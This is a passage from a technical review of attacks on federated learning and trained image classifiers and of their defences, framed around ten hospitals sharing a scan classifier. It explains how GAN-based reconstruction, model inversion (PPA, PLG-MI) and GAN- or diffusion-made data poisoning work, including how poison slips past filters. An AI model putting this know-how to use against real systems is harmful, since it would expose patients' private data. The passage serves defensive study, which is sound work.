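With $W = (2, 3)$ and $x = (4, 1)$, the correct product is 11. Let $R$ replace the first entry of $x$ with the sum of both entries, which gives (5, 1). The disguised weights are (2, 1), and their product with (5, 1) is still 11. A participant who holds only (2, 1) would get wrong answers on ordinary images, so they couldn't use the disguised layer as a discriminator.

Multiplication is easier to handle than the step that follows it, in which most networks set negative numbers to zero. Doing this to disguised numbers gives a different result from doing it to the real ones, so a protocol has to handle that step separately. The answers can also reveal the weights. In the example, a participant who could submit (1, 0) and (0, 1) and read the results would get 2 and 3, which are the secret weights. A practical scheme therefore has to protect the intermediate answers as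 well as the parameters.

*MP-CLF* reports that its scheme can completely resist the GAN attack, based on tests with MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. That is credible for an attacker who uses the blinded model as it comes, but the harder test is whether a participant can undo the blinding. The scheme is also built for fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer is linked to every unit in the next. Classifiers for scans are usually convolutional networks, which the 2021 protocol covers. Chen and colleagues report good accuracy and efficiency for that protocol on two real datasets.

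Huang and colleagues object that the 2021 protocol needs an additional trusted third party. The hospitals would have to find an organisation that will never collude with a participant, and rely on it in every round. If it did collude, the insider could recover the parameters. But this kind of defence covers more attacks during training than any other described here, because it also blocks insiders who use successive global models without a GAN.

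### Reducing the attacker's influence

Ordinary averaging mixes the attacker's parameters into every parameter of the global model. Huang and colleagues designed Fed-EDKD, short for Federated Ensemble Data-free Knowledge Distillation, to prevent this. The server keeps the participants' models separate and averages their outputs instead:

$$M_T(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} M^k(x)$$

Here $M^k$ is the model from participant $k$. With ten hospitals, a dishonest one controls only a tenth of this combined model. Sending all ten models to everyone would expose each hospital's model to the others, and the combined model would grow with every round. The server therefore trains one model of the original size to imitate the ten.

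The server needs images to train a new model to match the combined model's outputs, but it has none. It therefore trains a generator to produce images that the combined model classifies confidently and that are spread evenly over the classes. The images don't need to be recognisable to a person. The server trains the new model on them and sends it out as the next global model.

Huang and colleagues compared this method with simpler measures on MNIST, with the data spread evenly over ten participants. Clipping here limits the values in each update, and sparsification removes most of an update's entries.

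| Measure | Accuracy | Stopped recognisable digits? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | No |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.1 | 96.7% | No |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.2 | 93.8% | Yes |
| Clipping at 0.5 | 98.4% | No |
| Clipping at 0.1 | 97% | Yes |
| Removing 90% of entries | 99.0% | No |
| Fed-EDKD | 98.5% | Mostly |

In a further test with differential privacy, the digits became completely unrecognisable only at a reported privacy budget of 0.004, where accuracy fell to 91.65 per cent. A model could learn almost nothing if a budget that small covered all of training, so the figure probably applies to a single training step.

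Fed-EDKD did best in this comparison, but its advantage may be smaller for the hospitals. When each participant had only two kinds of digit, accuracy fell from 97.9 per cent with ordinary averaging to 94.7 per cent with Fed-EDKD. The server's processing time per round rose from about a thousandth of a second to 65 seconds, which hospitals could easily accept for a model this small. The face reconstructions lost almost all their features, although that test had only two participants.

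It is also unclear why the method works. Huang and colleagues attribute its success to the attacker's reduced influence. But the global model has now learned only from artificial images, so it may be a poor guide to what real ones look like, and the tests do not separate the two explanations. The difference matters if an employee trains a generator against each global model without uploading false labels, a passive attack that Hitaj and colleagues found works to some extent. Reducing the attacker's influence would not stop this attack, but a global model that is a poor discriminator might.

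Fed-EDKD also needs an honest server that can read every participant's model, which rules out secure aggregation. Clipping similarly needs someone other than the participant to enforce the limit, because a dishonest hospital would not clip its own update.

### Catching the attacker

*DeGain* checks each uploaded model before the server adds it to the global one. A model trained on falsely labelled images has parameters that differ in a consistent way from those of an honestly trained model. The server extracts data from the uploaded parameters and passes it to a meta-classifier, which classifies models instead of images and labels each upload as benign or malicious. To train the meta-classifier, the server would presumably need examples of both, which it could produce by running the attack itself on public data.

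*DeGain* reports detection accuracy of up to 90 per cent on MNIST and the AT&T faces. It also reports that the defence defeated the attack and left the global model nearly as useful as before. The defence requires no extra work from participants. Overall accuracy does not show how many honest participants the detector would wrongly flag.

The attacker needs several rounds, which gives the detector several chances to catch them. If the detector missed one tampered model in ten, and each miss were independent, an attacker would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through three rounds. The chance is higher in practice because the same person using the same method will upload similar models, so a detector that misses the first is likely to miss the next. The detector cannot catch the passive employee, because there is nothing wrong with their updates. It might also miss an insider whose manipulated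 gradients do not resemble the meta-classifier's training examples.

Letting the operator read individual updates for *DeGain* would also expose the hospitals to attacks by the server. In 2025, Wang et al. designed such an attack for medical images. It combines the participants' gradients with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps and was trained beforehand on public medical images.

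### Tests by other researchers

The evidence for Anti-GAN, class keys, the 2021 protocol, *MP-CLF* and *DeGain* appears to come only from their designers' experiments, mostly with digits, faces and other small pictures. Zhenzhu Chen, Anmin Fu and Robert Deng all worked on the last three defences, so those are not independent of one another.

Zhu and colleagues retested the attack with ten participants and got clearly recognisable digits after three rounds, whereas Huang and colleagues had needed 20. With 100 participants, the digits were worse but still recognisable. The two studies' set-ups differed, including in how long participants trained between rounds. It is safer for defenders to plan for the faster result. A defence has to be in place from the first round, and a detector that needs several rounds to identify an attack reliably may act too late.

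Zhu and colleagues conclude that none of the nine attacks they tested can effectively breach privacy in realistic federated learning. They consider the GAN attack unrealistic because it needs an extra output, but the version by Huang and colleagues does not need one.

*Exposing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Federated Learning* (Islam, Neupane and colleagues, 2025) reports that a GAN-based attack reconstructed brain MRI images typical of a chosen class, and that the attack does not depend on how the server combines the updates. If that is right, changing the aggregation rule, as Fed-EDKD does, may not be enough. The finding also makes a trial attack on the hospitals' own scans more urgent, because tests on images of digits are a poor guide to how much a reconstructed scan would reveal.

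### The choice for the ten hospitals

If the trial attack shows that a small class needs its own defence, class keys are the best choice. They work alongside secure aggregation because each hospital keeps its keys private and the server only has to add up updates. They also leave the scans intact.

Anti-GAN would be risky here. A few dozen scans is very little data for training a GAN, and the added noise could hide the small shadow that a radiologist looks for. The 2021 protocol would protect against more kinds of insider, but it needs an outside party that all ten hospitals trust. If they already have one, the protocol is worth trying. MP-CLF doesn't suit the kind of network the hospitals would normally use. Fed-EDKD and DeGain both conflict with secure aggregation.

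The hospitals should use long keys, of around 16,000 entries, because short ones failed to protect faces. When several hospitals treat the same disease, and so share a class, Sariyildiz and colleagues' method lets each make its own key. With two keys, the network's output settles halfway between them, and an image scores about 0.7 with each. By the same geometry, ten keys would lower the score to about 0.32. Sharing one key for pneumonia and keeping only the rare disease's key private would be simpler. The employee could then attack the pneumonia class, but their hospital already has pneumonia scans.

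After training, the paid service needs all the keys to run. The hospitals could send them only to the machine that answers customers. Each hospital would still have the shared network, but it would have to query the service about diseases for which it has no key. That would be less convenient than a complete local copy, but it would delay the employee's access to the rare disease's score.

If the hospitals run the averaging inside a trusted execution environment in a guarded building, they should also clip updates there. Clipping takes little compute, and the employee cannot skip a limit that the averaging program enforces. The right limit will depend on their model, since the limit of 0.1 comes from a test on digits.

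Before relying on the keys, the hospitals should train the model with all ten participants on scans they have permission to use. They should check whether it still learns well, since earlier tests stopped at five participants, and whether the trial attack fails with a random key but succeeds with the real one. If the attack fails with both, something other than the key is stopping it, and the hospitals may not need keys at all.

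## Defending a trained model against GAN-based inversion

Defences for federated learning act during training. Once training ends, every hospital holds a copy of the classifier, and anyone with a copy can attempt model inversion as often as they like without the server or other participants noticing. The hospitals therefore have to build any protection into the model before they distribute it.

### How the attack searches

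Zhang and colleagues called their 2019 attack GMI, for generative model inversion. After training a GAN on public images, the attacker searches for the noise input

$$\hat{z} = \arg\min_z \; \underbrace{-D(G(z))}_{\text{realism}} \; + \; \lambda \, \underbrace{\left(-\log f_y(G(z))\right)}_{\text{identity}}$$

Here $f_y$ is the target model's score for the chosen class $y$, and $D$ is the discriminator's score, which is higher for more realistic images. The weight $\lambda$ was 100 in the experiments. If the model gives a generated face a score of 0.01 for "Alice", the identity term is 4.6, and at a score of 0.9 it is 0.1. The attack ran for 1,500 steps from each of five random starts and kept the result with the lowest identity term.

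The generator also cleans up the signal that guides the search. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* that the gradient for each pixel is mostly noise. But the attacker never applies that gradient to the pixels. They use it to change $z$, and by the chain rule

$$\nabla_z L = J^{\top} \nabla_x L,$$

where $L$ is the loss and $J$ records how each entry of $z$ changes each pixel. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers and $z$ has far fewer, so the generator can change the image in relatively few directions, all of them towards other plausible faces. Whatever part of the pixel gradient matches none of those directions drops out. Peng, Han and colleagues also improved existing attacks by averaging the gradients from several slightly altered copies of each image, which cancels more of the noise.

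An attacker does not need many public images. When Zhang and colleagues cut the number of people in their public set from 1,000 to 100, attack accuracy fell by at most seven percentage points. Using a different photograph collection lowered it by more than 20 points, though rotating and cropping the faces to match recovered much of the loss. Large public collections of chest scans exist, so the hospitals should assume that an attacker can train a suitable generator.

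### Stronger attacks since 2019

GMI is now a weak attack. *Trap-MID* (Liu and Chen, 2024) tested three generations of attack on the same undefended face classifiers. GMI scored 14 per cent. KED-MI, from 2021, scored 56 per cent by using the target model to label the public images before training the GAN on them. PLG-MI, from 2023, scored 96 per cent with a generator that searches separately for each class.

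Those attacks worked on small images. *Plug & Play Attacks* (2022), by Struppek, Hintersdorf and others, introduced PPA, which works at high resolution and can use one ready-made face generator against many different targets. It has three stages:

1. Generate many random faces and keep those that the target model scores highest for the chosen class.
2. Adjust their noise inputs to raise the score further, randomly transforming the images along the way.
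3. Keep the results whose scores stay high when the images are transformed again.

PPA also replaces the logarithmic loss in the identity term with the Poincaré loss, which keeps the gradient useful for longer. With the logarithmic loss, the gradient shrinks as the model's confidence approaches one, so the search slows down before the face is right. PPDG, from 2024, adds a step that fine-tunes the generator on the attack's own best reconstructions.

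A defence that looked effective in 2020 may therefore have stopped only a weak attack. One of the defences below cut GMI's accuracy to 5 per cent in Liu and Chen's tests, but PLG-MI still reached 89 per cent against it.

### Why accurate models leak

Zhang and colleagues proved that the more a model relies on private features to predict a class, the more it reveals about them. Their experiments were consistent with this, as GMI scored 28 per cent against the simplest of three face networks and 46 per cent against the most advanced.

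The proof concerns what an ideal attacker could infer from the model. A real attacker has to search for that information by following gradients, and the search can fail. Defenders can therefore reduce what the model learns, which lowers its accuracy somewhat, or leave the information in place and obstruct the search. The second approach can appear equally effective in an experiment, but it is more vulnerable to an attacker who finds a better search method.

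### Keeping less of the input

Wang, Zhang and Jia (2020), in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization*, proposed MID, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}[L(y, f(x))] + \lambda \, I(X; \hat{Y})$$

$I(X;\hat{Y})$ is the mutual information between the input and the model's output, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Naming one of 1,000 equally common people takes about ten bits of information, but a list of 1,000 precise confidence scores can carry much more, and MID tries to remove the excess. Nobody can compute mutual information exactly for a large network, so MID makes the output of a middle layer partly random and penalises an estimate of how much information that layer keeps about the image. This works because the model's final output can contain no more information about the image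 than that layer does.

The penalty conflicts with the training objective, because a model needs information about an image to classify it. *Bilateral Dependency Optimization* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar penalty to a face classifier and found that raising the penalty's weight from 5 to 20 reduced test accuracy from about 85 per cent to about 0.15 per cent.

Their alternative, BiDO, penalises one kind of dependence and rewards another:

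$$L_{\text{BiDO}} = L + \lambda_x \sum_j d(X, Z_j) - \lambda_y \sum_j d(Z_j, Y)$$

$Z_j$ is the output of layer $j$, and $d$ measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other. One version of $d$ measures whether similar images produce similar outputs from the layer. The $\lambda_x$ term discourages this, while the $\lambda_y$ term encourages similar outputs for images with the same label. Two photographs of Alice in different light should produce similar outputs, but photographs of Alice and Bob in the same light should not.

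Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023) tested both methods against PPA in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*. On FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 people, the attack scored 94.3 per cent against an undefended network, 92.0 per cent against MID and 45.4 per cent against BiDO. BiDO lowered the network's test accuracy from 94.9 to 87.1 per cent. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Robustness*, found that BiDO needs an extensive search for its two weights and is sensitive to small changes in them.

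Ho and colleagues' own method, TL-DMI, restricts which parts of the network private data can change and keeps the loss the same. The developer trains the whole network on public images, freezes the early layers, and trains only the last few on the private images, so the early layers contain nothing from the private set.

The layers to freeze were chosen by estimating how strongly each layer affects classification and inversion. The last layers mattered most for classification, and the first few mattered a great deal for inversion. Early layers mainly detect edges and patches of colour, which are much the same in public and private images, so freezing them should reduce accuracy only slightly. The defence worked better when the public images were less like the private ones. A hospital might therefore get more protection by starting from ordinary photographs than from public chest scans, though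 its model would probably be less accurate.

### Hiding part of the training images

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Random Erasing vs. Model Inversion*, found a defence in a technique that developers already use to help models recognise partly hidden objects. Their method, MIDRE, covers a square of every training image with a uniform colour. Each time an image comes up in training, the program picks a share $a$ of its area, at least 10 per cent, and a random position for a square with sides of

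$$\sqrt{a \times W \times H}$$

pixels, where $W$ and $H$ are the image's width and height. For a 224 by 224 image with a quarter of its area erased, the square is 112 pixels across.

They then compared three ways to hide half of the pixels from a FaceScrub classifier and attacked each model with PPA.

| What training leaves out | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.69% | 87.12% |
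| Half of each image, in a new place each time | 93.77% | 15.98% |
| Half of each image, always in the same place | 86.69% | 14.86% |
| Half of each person's images in each pass | 97.21% | 87.59% |

Leaving out whole photographs did not weaken the attack, even though the model saw no more pixels than it did with erasing. Covering a square in every photograph stopped most of the attack, and moving the square restored most of the lost accuracy. Tran and colleagues explain that the model never sees a complete face, so it has less chance to learn features such as the distance between the eyes and the mouth. In the features the model uses, the reconstructions resemble the partly erased training images more than the originals.

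The paper also reports that erasing can improve the model's accuracy, but this depends on which undefended model is used for comparison. With 40 per cent of each image erased, the model scored 96.05 per cent, compared with 94.22 per cent for one undefended model and 97.69 per cent for another on the same data. Erasing did little against PLG-MI on small images, where attack accuracy fell from 71.0 to 66.6 per cent.

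Mixup is another established training technique. It blends pairs of training images, along with their labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.7, the model receives a picture that is 70 per cent Alice and 30 per cent Bob, and the correct output is 0.7 for Alice and 0.3 for Bob. The program draws a new $\lambda$ for each blend. Unlike Anti-GAN, which blends real images with generated ones, Mixup doesn't require the developer to train a GAN.

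### Misleading the search

Negative label smoothing changes only the labels. In ordinary training, the target for the correct class is 1 and the target for every other class is 0. Label smoothing replaces this list $y$ with

$$y' = (1-\alpha)\,y + \frac{\alpha}{C},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. Developers normally choose a small positive $\alpha$, which makes the model less sure of itself. Struppek and colleagues found that a negative $\alpha$ protects against inversion.

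Suppose the hospitals' classifier had four classes and $\alpha$ were −0.1. The target for the correct class would be 1.1 − 0.025 = 1.075, and the target for each of the others would be 0 − 0.025 = −0.025. The four still add up to one, but no real list of scores can match them. The loss becomes

$$-1.075 \log p_{\text{correct}} + 0.025 \sum_{\text{others}} \log p_k .$$

With ordinary labels, training can barely lower the loss further once the model gives the correct class a score of 0.997. With the labels used here, each tenfold cut in the three other scores lowers the loss by at least another 0.17, so training keeps raising the model's confidence.

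Struppek and colleagues used a small example to show how this disrupts the attack. They trained a network to separate three classes of points on a plane, then moved a point from one class until the network was over 95 per cent confident that it belonged to another. With ordinary labels, this search took 763 steps and stopped 3.23 units from the nearest real example. With positive smoothing, it took 3,113 steps but stopped only 0.65 units away. With negative smoothing, the network was confident almost everywhere except at the borders between classes, so the search stopped after 53 steps, just across the border and far from any real example.

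The effect carried over to faces. With $\alpha$ at −0.05, PPA's attack accuracy on FaceScrub fell from 94.3 to 14.3 per cent, and the model's test accuracy fell from 94.9 to 91.5. On a 1,000-person subset of the larger CelebA dataset, attack accuracy fell from 81.8 to 26.4 per cent and test accuracy from 87.1 to 83.6. The defence weakened PPA mostly in its second stage, where the gradient kept changing direction from one step to the next.

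Positive smoothing instead raised attack accuracy on CelebA to 92.9 per cent. It is a common setting and leaked most when each class had few training images, so the hospitals should check that their training code does not use it. Negative smoothing protected better when each class had more images, so it is less suited to rare diseases, which have few.

Liu and Chen's Trap-MID plants a false target for the attacker to find. For each class $y$, the developer makes a faint pattern $k_y$, called a trigger, and blends it into images:

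$$\Pi_y(x) = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\, k_y$$

The model learns to classify normal images correctly and to assign any image with Alice's trigger to Alice, even if it shows someone else. As in a GAN, a discriminator learns to spot the triggers while the developer adjusts them to avoid detection. An attacker who searches for a natural-looking image with a high score for Alice can then find a stranger's face with the trigger instead of Alice's face.

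Liu and Chen proved a condition under which the trap should attract inversion attacks. Let $\delta$ be how much better the model predicts the class from triggered images than from real images of that class, and $\varepsilon$ how far triggered images depart from ordinary ones. Given the class, the average log-likelihood of triggered images under the model then exceeds that of real images by at least $\delta - \varepsilon$. This bound is positive when the trigger strongly predicts the class but barely changes the image, although that does not guarantee that any particular attack will be misled.

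Trap-MID cut PLG-MI's attack accuracy from 95.8 to 6.2 per cent, while MID, BiDO and negative smoothing all left it near 90. The protected model's test accuracy fell from 86.2 to 81.4 per cent. A detector found signs of triggers in 79 per cent of the reconstructions, so the attack was apparently failing because it recovered the triggers, as intended.

Trap-MID works less well against LOMMA, an attack that first trains copies of the target model to imitate its outputs. The copies never see triggered images, so they don't learn the trap. One version of LOMMA scored 61 per cent against Trap-MID, compared with 79 per cent against an undefended model.

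Liu and Chen also describe NetGuard, an earlier defence that uses GAN-generated images to steer the attack towards an unrelated class. They list its limitations as protecting only one class and requiring public data and simulated attacks. Protecting one class might be enough for the hospitals.

### When the attacker sees only the outputs

Customers of the paid service see only the scores, so the hospitals can also defend the model by changing what it returns. In 2020, Yang and colleagues proposed prediction purification, which makes the lists of scores for different inputs more alike. Suppose two pneumonia scans get (0.93, 0.05, 0.02) and (0.84, 0.04, 0.12). A purifier might return roughly (0.89, 0.05, 0.06) for both. The diagnosis stays the same, but an attacker loses most of the small differences needed to judge whether the last change to an image helped.

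Peng, Lan and colleagues consider attacks on outputs relatively easy to defend against, and cite rounding the scores and adding noise to them as other options. But all of these defences have limits. Some inversion attacks, such as BREP-MI, use only the name of the winning class, which purification is supposed to leave unchanged. Purification also makes the service less useful to a clinic that wants to know how sure the model is, and it doesn't protect the copies that the hospitals keep.

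### Confidence in strangers' faces

The tests so far used different networks, attacks and undefended models, so their results are hard to compare. In November, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) put the main defences through the same test in *Confidently Wrong*. They trained ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 networks on FaceScrub and on 1,000 people from CelebA, then attacked them with PPA and PPDG. They also measured how confidently each model named someone when shown a person outside its training set. The results for ResNet-152 and PPA were as follows.

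| Defence | FaceScrub: test accuracy | FaceScrub: attack accuracy | Confidence on strangers | CelebA: test accuracy | CelebA: attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.39% | 85.93% | 0.42 | 91.78% | 73.26% |
| BiDO | 92.54% | 49.40% | 0.60 | 81.82% | 19.20% |
| TL-DMI | 91.71% | 25.89% | 0.48 | 75.51% | 24.52% |
| MIDRE | 90.60% | 23.33% | 0.88 | 76.80% | 34.80% |
| Mixup | 94.64% | 10.93% | 0.27 | 87.67% | 19.01% |
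| Negative smoothing | 92.21% | 16.00% | 0.90 | 86.92% | 37.28% |
| Trap-MID | 93.10% | 70.39% | 0.35 | 87.26% | 53.92% |

*The confidence column is for FaceScrub models.*

BiDO, MIDRE and negative smoothing work on different principles, but all three made the model overconfident about strangers. To test whether this mattered, Zhang, Lan and colleagues trained eight versions of each defence with different settings but similar test accuracy. For each defence, the versions that were more confident about strangers resisted the attack better, with correlations between −0.91 and −0.96.

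The explanation is similar to the one for points on a plane. PPA starts from faces of people the model has never seen. An undefended model gives these faces low scores for Alice, and the score rises as a face becomes more like hers. An overconfident model may give a face nearly the maximum score for Alice while it still looks like somebody else. The gradient then becomes very small, and the search stops early.

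They tested this explanation by changing confidence directly. A classifier's last layer produces raw scores, which a final step converts into confidence scores. Dividing the raw scores by a temperature $T$ above 1 makes the confidence scores less extreme without changing which class scores highest. For two classes with raw scores of 8 and 0, the leading class's confidence is 0.9997 at $T = 1$ and 0.73 at $T = 8$.

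As $T$ rose from 4 to 35, a defended model's confidence on people outside its training data fell from 0.90 to 0.37, and the attack's accuracy rose from 29 per cent (24 per cent in the paper's introduction) to 84 per cent. Test accuracy stayed around 94 per cent. Making an undefended model's outputs more extreme reduced attack accuracy from 90 to 56 per cent.

This is strong evidence that overconfidence causes much of the protection. That is a weakness in these defences, because the information about each face is still in the model, and anyone with the parameters can divide the raw scores by 35. But overconfidence doesn't explain all of the protection, since the softened model still resisted the attack slightly better than an undefended one. BiDO+, a version of BiDO that also trains on strangers' faces, lowered confidence on strangers to 0.22 and still held the attack to 52 per cent.

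Mixup gave the lowest attack accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of data, network and attack, and it made the model less confident about people outside its training data. It reduced test accuracy by at most 4.1 points. Blended labels alone cannot explain the protection, because positive label smoothing also softens the labels, yet the attack still reached 86.27 per cent accuracy against it. Blending the images must matter too, but how it helps is less clear. The attack's gradients were weaker against Mixup, and the model's features for photographs of different people were closer together.

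Mixup's lead may be smaller than these results suggest. Zhang, Lan and colleagues chose Mixup's strength on FaceScrub with ResNet-152, the same test that produced the fall from 85.93 to 10.93 per cent. They kept that setting for the other tests, where Mixup still did well, but on CelebA with ResNet-152 its lead over BiDO under PPA was only 0.19 points, well within the variation between runs. For the other defences, they used settings from the original papers. Tran and colleagues had reported a better result for MIDRE on FaceScrub with ResNet-152, with 95.47 per cent test accuracy and 15.97 per cent attack accuracy, so the comparison may not show every defence at its best.

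Trap-MID's weak result against PPA is harder to attribute to settings. Trap-MID may have done better against PLG-MI because that attack trains its generator using the target model, so the generator can learn to produce the triggers. PPA uses a pretrained generator, which may rarely produce them.

All these figures come from standard attacks, and an attacker who adapts to a defence may recover more. Some of the defences also make a model easier to fool with altered inputs. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) tests models against both inversion and altered inputs.

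### Systems that must reject unknown people

A face recognition system at a staff door usually rejects anyone whose highest confidence score falls below a threshold. If the model gives strangers an average confidence of 0.90, a threshold that used to work will let many of them in under an employee's name. A police watchlist would produce false alarms for the same reason.

The operator can raise the threshold, but whether that helps depends on the defence. Zhang, Lan and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it accepted 95 per cent of photographs of known people. The undefended model then accepted 19 per cent of strangers, compared with 23 per cent for the model defended with BiDO, 28 per cent with MIDRE and 98 per cent with negative smoothing.

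BiDO therefore does less harm than its average confidence suggests, if someone resets the threshold. At this setting, negative smoothing pushes so many scores close to one that known and unknown people are nearly impossible to separate. A system that only checks a claimed identity can avoid the problem by storing face data with a fuzzy extractor like the one Prabhakar and colleagues designed.

The hospitals' classifier has a similar problem, because clinics will sometimes send a scan showing a disease that isn't among its labels. A doctor knows to look again if the score for pneumonia is 0.45, but may not if it is 0.99. Zhang, Lan and colleagues mention medical diagnosis as an area at risk, although they tested only faces.

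### Choosing a defence for the hospitals' classifier

If the hospitals keep copies of the classifier and have small classes to protect, they should try Mixup first. Each hospital can blend its own scans without trusting anyone, and the server can still use secure aggregation. The hospital that treats the rare disease can blend its scans of that disease with its pneumonia scans.

Mixup also suits scans better than erasing. If a random square covers a small tumour, the model trains on a healthy-looking lung labelled "tumour". An even blend halves the tumour's contrast, but it also halves the target score. The tumour may still become too faint to learn from, so the hospitals should measure the detection rate for each disease separately. A two-point fall in overall accuracy could hide a much larger drop for a disease with 40 patients.

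TL-DMI is a reasonable second choice. It is easy to add to federated training, because the hospitals would exchange only the last few layers, and it raised the model's confidence on strangers only slightly. It reduced accuracy slightly on FaceScrub but by 16 points on CelebA. Negative smoothing is a poor fit for a service that sells confidence scores.

Hospitals that use class keys, and keep them on the machine that answers customers, have less need for these defences unless someone steals the keys along with the model. Mixup should work with class keys in principle, since a hospital can compute the blended loss from its own keys, but the hospitals would have to check that training still succeeds.

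The evidence for these defences comes almost entirely from faces, where each class is one person. Before choosing a defence, the hospitals should train a generator on public chest scans and run PPA against their classifier with and without Mixup. If the attack recovers only generic scans from the undefended model, a defence would reduce accuracy for little gain in privacy.

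## Defending training against GAN-made poison

A poisoner at one of the ten hospitals wants the shared classifier to make mistakes, but the server averages their updates with those of the other hospitals. *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (Abad, Picek and colleagues, 2022) reports that poisoned training data is not very effective in federated learning because honest participants' updates counteract it. To do lasting damage, the poisoner usually has to contribute for many rounds without the server removing them, and a generator can help with that.

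### What a generator adds

The attack in *PoisonGAN* (2021) lets a hospital that has never treated the rare disease generate scans of it to mislabel. It uses successive global models to regenerate other participants' samples, much as the insider reconstruction attack does. The attacker then gives the images false labels or uses them to plant a backdoor, which makes the model misclassify only inputs that carry a chosen mark. *Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection System* (2021) describes a 2019 attack that also copied private data with a GAN before changing the labels. Class keys should make the samples harder to regenerate, because this kind of generator needs the target class's score.

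PoisonGAN leaves a fairly obvious trace because its labels contradict its images, so training moves the attacker's model in a direction that honest data would not. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *PCDM* that the resulting models usually differ a lot from honest ones. In their experiments, adding GAN-made images to ordinary label changes lowered the global model's accuracy by at most another 1.4 percentage points. But they used a ready-made GAN to enlarge data the attackers already had, so the experiments don't measure how much attackers gain from obtaining a class they lack.

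VagueGAN is harder to spot because it does its damage through noise in legitimate-looking images instead of false labels. *A GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack Against Federated Learning Systems and Its Countermeasure* (2024), by several of the same researchers, presents both the attack and a defence. In later tests by Sun and colleagues, 30 attackers among 100 participants reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 55.7 to 39.4 per cent. Changing labels alone reduced it to 46.7 per cent. The attackers' models fall within the range of the honest ones but vary much less.

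### What the usual filters assume

The common general filters replace the average with something less sensitive to extreme values. Zafar, Teixeira and Toor (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks*, describe several. The median takes the middle value of each parameter. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Krum compares whole updates and keeps the one closest to its neighbours, which means the one with the lowest

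$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2 ,$$

where $u_i$ is the update from participant $i$ and $N_i$ is the set of updates nearest to it. Multi-Krum keeps several low-scoring updates and averages them.

Suppose four honest hospitals want to change a parameter by 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a poisoner sends 40. The average is 10.8, but the median is 4, close to the honest median of 3.5. If the poisoner sends 5 instead, the median is still 4, and the poisoner's value looks normal. The median limits what an attacker can do in one round, but it gives the server no reason to remove them.

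*Fairis* (2026) points out that these methods all assume malicious updates are statistical outliers. VagueGAN's updates are not unusually far from other updates. Attackers can sometimes avoid standing out without a GAN, too. Abad and colleagues describe one who added mislabelled network traffic gradually and got past filters that group similar updates.

Filtering can also reduce accuracy more than the attack does. On CIFAR-10 without an attack, Sun and colleagues measured 90.25 per cent accuracy with plain averaging and 83.51 per cent with Multi-Krum. When 30 per cent of participants sent poison made by a diffusion model, plain averaging reached 84.73 per cent. Zafar and colleagues found no such loss from filtering, but in their attack-free test they set Multi-Krum to discard nothing.

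Some of the failures in these experiments also come from random sampling of participants. With 30 attackers among 100 participants, the median left a digit classifier at 10 per cent accuracy under a random-noise attack, no better than guessing. The server picked ten participants at random each round, so about four rounds in 100 would include six or more attackers, and the median cannot protect against a majority of attackers. This problem does not arise when ten hospitals all train in every round and only one is a poisoner.

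### Inspection and secure aggregation

A filter works by comparing individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server. In the earlier masking example, three hospitals' true changes were 4, 7 and 1, with a median of 4. The server received 59, 95 and 58, whose median is 59. The masks cancel when the server adds the updates together, but not when it takes a median, measures the distance between updates or tests one hospital's model.

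The hospitals would therefore have to run any such filter inside a trusted execution environment, as suggested earlier.

### How the consistency check works

VagueGAN's designers call their countermeasure Model Consistency-Based Defence (MCD). It periodically checks the distribution of each participant's model parameters, because checking every round takes more computing and can raise many false alarms. Sun and colleagues outline how this kind of check works.

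1. The server stores the models that each participant uploads over several rounds.
2. It reduces each model to a few numbers that capture the main differences between models, commonly with principal component analysis. Comparing millions of raw parameters would be slow.
3. It compares each participant's set of reduced models with everyone else's and calculates a score for how unusual the set is.
4. It flags participants whose scores exceed a threshold, which it sets from a statistic such as the mean or median score.

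The check works against VagueGAN because GANs tend to produce too little variety, a failure that Goodfellow and colleagues called "the Helvetica scenario". When a generator makes similar images, the models trained on them also turn out similar.

Suppose each model can be reduced to a single number. Over five rounds, an honest hospital's models are 2, 5, 3, 6 and 4, while the poisoner's are 3.9, 4.1, 4.0, 4.2 and 3.8. Both average 4, so a filter that compares positions can't tell them apart. But the honest hospital's standard deviation is 1.4 and the poisoner's is 0.14, a tenfold difference that can't be seen in any single round.

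### How well MCD worked

The accuracy MCD can recover depends on the task. In tests by Sun and colleagues, VagueGAN with 20 per cent attackers lowered accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 88.0 to 85.9 per cent, so even perfect detection could recover only about two points. On CIFAR-100, perfect detection could recover about 13 points, but the task is harder and honest models may vary differently on it.

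The designers say that MCD identifies most existing poisoning attacks, not just those that use GANs, and their follow-up work partly supports this. Sun and colleagues compared eight detection methods against seven attacks on Fashion-MNIST and found that MCD did relatively well against added noise and GAN-made poison. Most of the methods caught label changes, so MCD adds less against those attacks.

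MCD failed against the same group's new attack, which makes poison with a diffusion model. That generator's output is more varied than a GAN's, and the resulting models were as spread out as honest ones. The finding is credible because it counts against the group's own defence. MCD offers only narrow assurance because it relies on low variety, which is a trace of GANs rather than of poison in general. In the group's timings, the diffusion-based generator took only about 11 or 12 per cent longer than VagueGAN to produce the same number of images.

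### Checking updates with a generator on the server

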